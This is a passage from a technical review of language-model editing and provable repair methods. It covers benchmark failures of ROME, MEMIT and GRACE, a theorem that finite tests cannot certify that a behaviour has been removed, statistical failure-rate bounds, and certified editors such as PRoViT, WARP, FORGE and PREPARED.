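For ROME and MEMIT, the largest drop came from letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, but then kept repeating his name. Yang and colleagues told the judge to mark repeated answers as incorrect, so some of these failures come from how the model wrote its answer, and it may still have learned the fact.

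GRACE failed for a different reason. The instruction may have moved the prompt's hidden state outside the deferral radius, so that the original model answered, and that model had been wrong on every question in the set. This is likelier than the explanation from Yang and colleagues, who attribute GRACE's low scores mainly to errors that follow a correct answer, because GRACE produced hardly any correct answers with the instruction in place. Their explanation fits better without the instruction, where success fell from 99.2% to 30.1% when the model chose where to stop.

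The average of 38.5% combines very different results. On Llama-2 7B, ROME succeeded on 58.5% of questions, MEMIT on 55.2% and GRACE on 1.2%. After 1,000 edits made one after another, the average across editors and models was about 10%. GRACE had a perfect locality score in that test, meaning it left all the unrelated answers unchanged, but this is easy for an editor that rarely applies its edits. It corrected only about 2% of the edited questions.

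### Failures that the usual prompts miss

A test can use realistic generation and still leave out the prompts that would expose a fault. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added the word "not" to the edited prompts. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer on 98.2% of the original CounterFact prompts and on 69.4% of the negated ones. It would often say both that Darrieux's native language is English and that it is not. Their claim that all nine editors they tested fail completely on all four datasets is too strong, because on one dataset, Wiki-CounterFact, MEMIT gave the new answer on only 6.2% of the negated prompts.

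Standard editing tests can also miss the collapse of a whole model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) found that three of five model-editor combinations fell to chance on a general knowledge test after 1,000 edits, while edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal.

### Why no finite set of tests is enough

Researchers can add negated prompts and general knowledge tests to a benchmark, but Uddin and colleagues proved that no finite set of tests can guarantee that an edit has removed a behaviour throughout a continuous region of inputs. In their theorem, one of the network's outputs is positive when the behaviour occurs, and the edit should make that output zero or negative everywhere in the region. For any finite list of test points, they construct an edited network that passes at every point but still shows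 the behaviour elsewhere in the region. The behaviour can survive in an arbitrarily small fraction of the region.

The construction hides a narrow spike between the test points. Take one input coordinate, x. A finite list of tests leaves gaps between its values of x. Choose a gap with its centre at c, and add three neurons that together compute

tent(x) = β[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)]

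This function is zero up to c − w, rises to βw at c, and falls back to zero at c + w. It stays at zero after that because the three slopes cancel. If the network's output is otherwise zero, subtracting βw/2 makes it negative at every test point but leaves it positive in the middle of the gap.

Suppose an engineer tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. With c = 0.55, w = 0.04 and β = 50, the spike is 2 units high, so the network subtracts 1. The output is −1 at all eleven test points, but it is positive between 0.53 and 0.57. Before the edit, other neurons hid the spike by keeping the output positive across the whole region. The edit removes those neurons but leaves the spike.

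Choosing each test based on earlier results still doesn't prove that an edit works if the procedure is deterministic. Suppose a working edit passes. One can record the tested points and add a spike to the network's output between them. The faulty network would give the same outputs at those points, so the procedure would run the same tests and pass it too.

Uddin and colleagues built such a network with two inputs. It passed tests at 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs. A solver that analysed the weights then found an input that still produced the behaviour. This input lay in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

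They also looked for hidden failures that nobody had constructed. They trained 80 small networks for each input size from two to five. None of the networks with two or three inputs had hidden failures, but three of the 160 with four or five inputs did. All three had passed tests on a full grid and on 1,000 random inputs, as well as checks that another behaviour was intact. Two million further random inputs also missed the regions where the failures survived, so with 95% confidence those regions make up less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space. Ordinary use would almost never reach a region that small, but somebody searching for a failure might.

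The theorem covers deterministic tests that only observe the network's outputs, not randomised testing or analysis of the weights. Knowing the structure of an edit can help a lot. For example, ROME's change to a layer is linear, so in GPT-2 XL the changes at 6,400 linearly independent keys determine the change at every other key. Similarly, GRACE's design guarantees that it changes nothing when its gate is closed, so showing this doesn't require sampled prompts.

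The theorem also requires a continuous region, whereas prompts are discrete. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many prompts, so testing all of them would be a proof, but there are far too many to test. A spike in the space of hidden states may also be harmless, because there may be no prompt that produces a vector inside it.

### What random testing can establish

Random tests can't prove that an edit never fails, but they can limit how often it fails. If an edit fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all pass is

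(1 − p)^n

If an edited model fails on 0.3% of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 prompts is about 5%. An engineer who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For n prompts with no failures, the limit is about 3/n. If 20 of the 1,000 prompts fail, the limit rises to about 2.9%.

This calculation works for a model of any size and would apply to all four editors. But with a limit of 0.3%, a service that receives a million such prompts a day could still fail on up to 3,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require testing about three million prompts without a failure.

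Random tests could have caught the constructed spike. The grid spacing implies that the spike fills about 0.15% of the region, so 300 random inputs would miss it about 64% of the time, but 3,000 would miss it only about 1%.

A limit on the failure rate estimated from test prompts applies only to the distribution those prompts came from. A low failure rate on zsRE's unrelated facts does not limit the failure rate on neighbouring subjects, or on prompts from users who search for failures. The limit also assumes that the prompts are independent. The ten neighbouring prompts in each CounterFact record share a relation and an answer, so 1,000 prompts from 100 records provide less evidence than 1,000 prompts drawn independently. An engineer who has used a set of prompts to tune an editor needs new ones for the final test.

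Testing an editor on many edits is also different from testing one edit on many prompts. Caddeo and colleagues measured a 0.4% collapse rate for single ROME edits. At that rate, a trial of 100 edits would include no collapse about two-thirds of the time.

### BlockCert: a certificate for a finite list

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) attaches certificates to copies of transformer blocks and to edits of them. Each certificate records the prompts, the measured differences from the original model and a digital fingerprint of each file. Anyone with the files can repeat the calculation and check that the results match.

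In the main editing example, Andric tried to make TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, refuse harmful requests by scaling the output of one MLP block to 33% of its original size. On 24 test prompts, the edited model refused 3 of the 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered the harmless ones. The edit changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23.

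These maxima cover only the traced prompts, and Andric states that the certificates give no information about unseen inputs. BlockCert therefore provides a pointwise guarantee and a reliable record of how to reproduce it. Uddin and colleagues add that the size of a change does not show what the model now does. A large change could leave the unwanted behaviour intact, and a small one could damage something else.

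Andric also proves a theorem that could extend the result beyond the traced prompts. It multiplies the largest possible error in each block by limits on how much the later blocks can amplify it, then adds the results. But Andric measured the errors only on traced prompts, and the estimated amplification limits are roughly 160,000 to 600,000 per block. If each of the six blocks after the edited one amplified the change by 200,000, the limit on the final change would be about 10^32, while the observed change was 42.23. A useful region guarantee would need much tighter limits.

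### Which claims a benchmark can support

A single failure disproves the claim that an edit always works, but an edit that passes any number of tests could still fail on an untested prompt. The table applies this reasoning to common claims about editors.

| Claim | What a benchmark can show |
|---|---|
| The edited model answers these listed prompts correctly | It can prove this for the exact model and settings tested, until someone makes another edit that affects those prompts |
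| The edit rarely fails on prompts of this kind | It can set a limit on the failure rate, if the prompts are an independent random sample |
| One editor works better than another | It can support this for the prompts and scoring used, but the ranking may change with either |
| The edit changes no unrelated answer | It can disprove this, but proving it requires analysis of the editor or the weights |
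| The model has lost an unwanted behaviour | It can disprove this, but passing cannot prove it unless the test covers every possible input |

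## What guaranteed edits of transformers have achieved

Since 2024, several groups have edited transformers and proved properties of the edited models. Most of the proofs cover a finite list of inputs, which an engineer could also check by running the edited model on each one. The solver is useful because it searches for a single weight change that works for the whole list, including inputs whose answers should stay the same. Two of the methods provide proofs for continuous regions of embeddings, but either the regions or the models are very small.

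### PRoViT: thousands of listed images

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) introduced PRoViT, a repair method for image classifiers that process patches of an image similarly to how a language model processes tokens. It changes only the final linear layer, where requiring the correct label to score highest gives a set of linear inequalities. The standard linear program for this layer ran out of memory beyond 700 images. PRoViT changes only the weights of labels that occur in the repair set, and requires each image's correct label to score higher than any label did in the original network. It repaired 700 images in 261 seconds, compared with 28,115 seconds for the standard program.

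In another test, PRoViT repaired 10,000 images with simulated fog, frost, snow or glare, from 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.02 percentage points on one network and 0.05 on another, and accuracy on other corrupted images from those classes rose by more than 31 points. The proof covers only the 10,000 repaired images. But the scores of the other 980 labels stay the same for every possible image, so a prediction can change only to or from one of the 20 repaired labels. The method doesn't guarantee that the loss of accuracy will be small. When Nawas and colleagues repaired 2,000 images in ResNet152, a classifier that isn't a transformer, its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 11 points.

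*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compared PRoViT with the paper's own method, RepTran, which searches for better values for a few hundred weights suspected of causing the errors and offers no proof. It used 18 groups of misclassified images and tested both methods on images not used for the repairs. The version of PRoViT that fine-tunes briefly before solving the linear program fixed 5% more errors than RepTran on average and broke 20% fewer correct predictions, but took 51% longer. The version without fine-tuning ran out of time on 5 of the 9 groups from the larger dataset.

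Ishimoto and colleagues also counted the images that only one method broke and that it broke in all five runs. PRoViT with fine-tuning broke between 48 and 199 such images for each type of error and dataset, usually several times as many as RepTran. RepTran's count may be lower, despite its higher average, because its search is random and could break different images in each run, which this count would miss. The researchers also applied PRoViT to the last feed-forward block instead of the final layer it was designed for, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the original method. Even so, it shows that a repair proven to work on the repair set can still cause new errors on other images.

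### WARP: listed sentences and a preservation set

A sentiment classifier's final layer has only two rows of weights, one for "positive" and one for "negative", which leaves little room for repairs. WARP therefore edits the layer before it. If v is the vector entering that layer, the scores are

s = W_c σ(Wv + b) + b_c

and only W changes. The gap between the correct label y and its strongest rival c is not linear in W, because of the nonlinear function σ. WARP uses the approximation

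gap(W + ΔW) ≈ gap(W) + (w_y − w_c)ᵀ J ΔW v

where w_y and w_c are rows of W_c, and J holds the slopes of σ at the current weights. A quadratic program then minimises

(ρ/2)‖ΔW‖² + λ Σ ξ_i

subject to two kinds of constraint. The approximate gap must be at least 1 − ξ_i for each input to repair, and at least 0.3 for each input in the preservation set. The slack ξ_i allows a step to fall short on a repair at a cost, but the preservation constraints have no slack. To keep the program small, WARP also restricts ΔW to rank two.

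After each step, WARP recomputes the slopes and solves again, until every repaired input has a true gap of at least 1. A one-weight example, not from the paper, shows why it needs several steps. Suppose the gap is 2 tanh(w) − 1, w starts at 0, and the target is 0.5. The first step uses the slope at w = 0, which is 2, and moves w to 0.75, where the true gap is only 0.27. The next two steps raise the gap to 0.47 and then 0.499.

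The repair guarantee is exact because the stopping rule uses the true network. The preservation theorem is weaker because its proof treats the approximated gap as the true gap. Hsu and colleagues checked the finished networks and found that 2 of 800 preserved inputs in one sentiment model, and 14 of 800 in another, had margins slightly below 0.3, though both models still classified all 800 correctly.

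In each of four tests, the repair gave every listed input the intended label, but accuracy on held-out text fell. The entailment task asks whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and task | Inputs repaired | Inputs preserved | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 108 of 108 | 800 of 800 | 98.2% → 91.4% | 22.3% → 69.0% |
| BERT, sentiment | 105 of 105 | 800 of 800 | 98.5% → 92.7% | 23.2% → 64.7% |
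| DistilBERT, entailment | 47 of 47 | 200 of 200 | 99.2% → 83.8% | 37.4% → 44.1% |
| BERT, entailment | 50 of 50 | 200 of 200 | 99.0% → 86.2% | 39.3% → 47.9% |

These falls understate the damage. Before the repair, WARP may briefly fine-tune the edited layer and the classifier on eight other examples, so that the edited layer has more influence on the scores. Hsu and colleagues held out only texts that the model classified correctly after this step. In the first test, the repair itself therefore broke 172 of the 2,000 held-out reviews (8.6%), while preserving all 800 reviews on its list, which came from the same dataset. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to those 800 successes because the solver had used the reviews as constraints. In a random sample, 800 successes would put the failure rate below 0.4%.

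Hsu and colleagues also varied the size of the preservation set for DistilBERT on the sentiment task:

| Inputs preserved | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

An accuracy of 0.8% on a task with two answers means the model reversed nearly all of its answers. This is probably because the repair set contained only mistakes, so reversing every answer would fix them all. Reversal would also explain the high score on unseen attacks. The model got 20.9% of these right just before the repair, so the opposite answers would score 79.1%.

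#### The certified radius

WARP also certifies a small ball around each repaired input's vector v. Within it, the label cannot change. The radius is

ε = gap / (2L), where L = ‖W‖ · ‖W_c‖

and the double bars stand for the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The gap is a difference between two scores, so it can change up to √2 times as fast as L allows. The factor of 2 in the formula more than covers this, and the certificate remains valid.

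In the first test, the median certified radius was 0.211, and random changes to v typically had to be about 25 times larger than the radius before one changed the label. Only 5 of the 1,207 attack texts lay within 20 times the certified radius of a repaired input. A large radius doesn't show that a repair is good, since without a preservation set the median rose to 1.057 in a model that was wrong about almost everything.

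### FORGE: listed positions in generated text

Generated text has no single correct next word, so FORGE first has to construct a specification. It runs a toxicity classifier on the text as the model writes it, and stops at the first point where the score exceeds 0.1. It then removes each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one most responsible. At that position, it tries the model's 30 likeliest tokens and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones. The highest-scoring acceptable token, j, must then beat each of the leading toxic tokens, t:

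(W_j − W_t)ᵀ h ≥ 0.1

As in the Millikan example, h is the final hidden state and W is the output matrix. The gap is exactly linear in W as long as the preceding text stays the same, so FORGE doesn't need WARP's repeated approximations. This requires the output matrix to be separate from the input embeddings. GPT-2 normally uses one matrix for both, so an engineer would have to copy it first.

The quadratic program includes similar inequalities for positions FORGE has already repaired and for 50 neutral prompts. If FORGE finds a solution, all these margins hold exactly. But a new word changes the text that follows, which may contain another toxic word. FORGE therefore generates the whole continuation again and rolls back the edit if the toxicity score has risen by more than 0.02.

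FORGE compares each step with the one before and allows up to 15 repairs per prompt, so the score could rise by 0.3 in total without failing a test. This didn't happen on GPT-2, where nine prompts needed repair. FORGE accepted 16 edits, rolled back one, and brought all nine prompts below the threshold. Comparing each step with the original score would prevent this cumulative rise.

The commit-or-roll-back test covers only the prompt being repaired. Later repairs change the same weights, so an earlier prompt's toxicity score could rise again unless FORGE retests it. The saved inequalities preserve the earlier token choices, but they don't limit the whole continuation's toxicity score.

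Hsu and colleagues also applied the same test to edits from an AlphaEdit-style editor. This editor changes MLP layers to favour the acceptable token and uses AlphaEdit's projection to limit disturbance elsewhere. It does not certify the token margins, but its accepted edits have the same guarantee about the toxicity score. The table shows results on 1,886 prompts that neither editor had used, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text.

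| Model | Toxicity, output-layer editor | Perplexity, output-layer editor | Toxicity, AlphaEdit-style editor | Perplexity, AlphaEdit-style editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −70.9% | +7.4% | −91.4% | +3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −75.5% | +6.9% | −71.6% | +0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −90.1% | +6.3% | −70.5% | +0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −87.3% | +20.4% | −88.0% | +20.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −75.9% | +11.9% | −93.7% | +10.5% |

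LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning, raised perplexity by between 21% and 188% on these models. FORGE is clearly better, but no proof covers its improvement on new prompts. On GPT-2, repairing nine prompts cut average toxicity on 1,886 other prompts by 71%. This was possible only because changing the output matrix also affects other hidden states. The higher perplexity probably has the same cause.

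FORGE's updates can currently change every row of W, but FORGE could adopt PRoViT's restriction to listed labels. If an edit changed only the rows for the tokens in its inequalities, every other token's score would stay the same in every context. At any single step, the model's top choice could then change only to or from one of the listed tokens.

### PREPARED: small boxes around sentences

Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, prove that an edited network meets its specification throughout a region. Their method, PREPARED, uses a single linear program, without listing the region's corners. Suppose a network computes ReLU(wx) with w = 1, and the specification requires an output of at most 1 for every x from 1 to 2. Any number u with u ≥ w and u ≥ 2w is an upper limit on wx over the whole interval, whatever the sign of w.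 Both conditions are linear in w, so the program can add u ≤ 1 and find the smallest change to the weight that meets the specification, which gives w = 0.5.

This requires fixed limits on x. Beyond the first edited layer, the limits depend on the new weights, so PREPARED freezes the weights in later layers and adjusts only their biases. It can therefore miss a repair that exists, but any repair it returns is sound.

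Tao and Thakur used PREPARED on a 12-layer BERT sentiment classifier, editing only the last layers to make this feasible. The edit was meant to keep the label correct anywhere in a box around a sentence's embeddings, with every entry varying by up to 0.0001. A verifier could confirm this for 60 of 66 sentences before the edit and for all 66 afterwards, while test accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. Fine-tuning for the same property reduced the number confirmed from 60 to 52. With boxes five times as wide, PREPARED succeeded on all 26 sentences that the verifier could handle, and accuracy fell to 82.42%. PREPARED's proof does not limit how the edit changes the classifier's output outside the boxes.

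Tao and Thakur also cite the APRNN paper as showing that REASSURE is unsound and incomplete. This claim contradicts Fu and Li's theorems and is another reason to verify a patched network separately.

### Certified mechanistic edits: removing one skill and keeping another

Uddin and colleagues proved that no finite set of deterministic tests can certify that a skill has been removed from a model, but they also built edits that come with a certificate of removal. Each model they edited has two skills with exact rules, such as detecting whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks. The certificate proves that one skill is absent throughout a region of embeddings and that the other still works throughout its own region.

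Their most complete result is for a transformer with six input tokens, hidden states of eight numbers, and simple threshold gates in place of the usual attention function. The solver lets each token's embedding be any mixture of the vocabulary's embeddings, so one proof covers every possible prompt. It also allows for noise in each embedding, with removal guaranteed for noise of up to 0.0156 and preservation for noise of up to 0.0125. The preserved skill tolerated noise of up to 0.0344 before the edit, so the edit left it correct but less tolerant of noise. With hidden states of 16 numbers, the solver ran out of time when noise was included.

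Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation on a standard two-layer transformer with hidden states of 64 numbers. This method carries upper and lower limits on the model's values from each layer to the next. It never certifies a false claim but can fail to certify a true one. The edit blocked attention at chosen positions. The table compares the certified radii with the smallest noise at which an automated attack succeeded.

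| Claim | Certified radius | First successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| One skill is removed | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| The other skill gives a positive output where it should | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| The other skill gives a negative output where it should | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

Replacing one token with another moves the embeddings by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removal. A certified ball around one prompt therefore contains no other prompt. If the model receives only ordinary text, the certificate covers no more than a test of that one prompt would. It is useful mainly when the model can also receive vectors that don't come from text, such as those from an image encoder. PREPARED's boxes probably have the same limitation, since they are even smaller.

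The experiments also compared deleting neurons with steering, which adds a constant vector to the hidden layer. In a small network with one hidden layer, deleting neurons that feed only the unwanted skill left the other skill's output exactly the same for every input. Steering changed that output, and a strong dose reduced the preserved skill's certified radius from 0.0996 to 0.0656. In the threshold-gate transformer, no dose of steering removed one skill and preserved the other. ROME and MEMIT are closer to steering in this respect, because they shift values that later layers use for many other answers.

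All of these proofs require an exact rule for what the model should do. Tao and Thakur note that such rules can be hard to write for chatbot safety. They are also hard to write for the consequences of a changed fact.

### Which parts could be added to the four editors

FORGE's commit-or-roll-back test would be the easiest part to add to ROME and MEMIT, since it already works with an AlphaEdit-style editor. An engineer would check the edited prompts, a list of neighbouring facts and perplexity on ordinary text, and restore the old weights if any check failed. This would catch cases where a single ROME edit ruins the model. With GRACE and SERAC, rolling back mostly means deleting the new entry, though GRACE would also have to restore any radius the edit had changed.

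An engineer could run FORGE's quadratic program after a ROME or MEMIT edit. The engineer would compute the edited model's final hidden states for the listed prompts, then adjust the output matrix so that the new answer scores highest on edited prompts and the old answer scores highest on neighbouring ones. If a solution exists, the margins are exact. But the next ROME edit would change the hidden states, and the engineer would have to solve the program again.

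One could also apply WARP's constraints to the layer that ROME edits. ROME's equation W'k* = v* is linear in the weights, so a quadratic program can include it alongside approximate preservation constraints for listed prompts. In GPT-2 XL, the approximation would have to hold across about 30 further layers despite ROME's large weight changes, so it might well fail the final check.

SERAC's scope classifier is a better match for WARP and PREPARED because it sorts text into two classes, as the sentiment models do. WARP could correct listed routing mistakes while still sending listed unrelated prompts to the base model. But the held-out losses in WARP's tests suggest that the repair could misroute many unlisted prompts.

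For GRACE, a linear program could choose the replacement value z if the codebook acted on the final hidden state, just before the output matrix. The logit gap between tokens i and j would then be (W_i − W_j)ᵀ z for every prompt in the ball, so the program could guarantee the next token throughout the ball, with an exact margin. A longer answer would need an entry for each token. However, final hidden states mostly reflect which word comes next, so unrelated questions with the same original answer might fall into the same ball.

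If GRACE edits an earlier layer, bound propagation could in principle show that the value it stores gives the right answer whenever the other tokens' hidden states stay within a stated range. Uddin and colleagues have done this kind of calculation for two layers, but an edit in the middle of a current language model would have dozens of layers above it.
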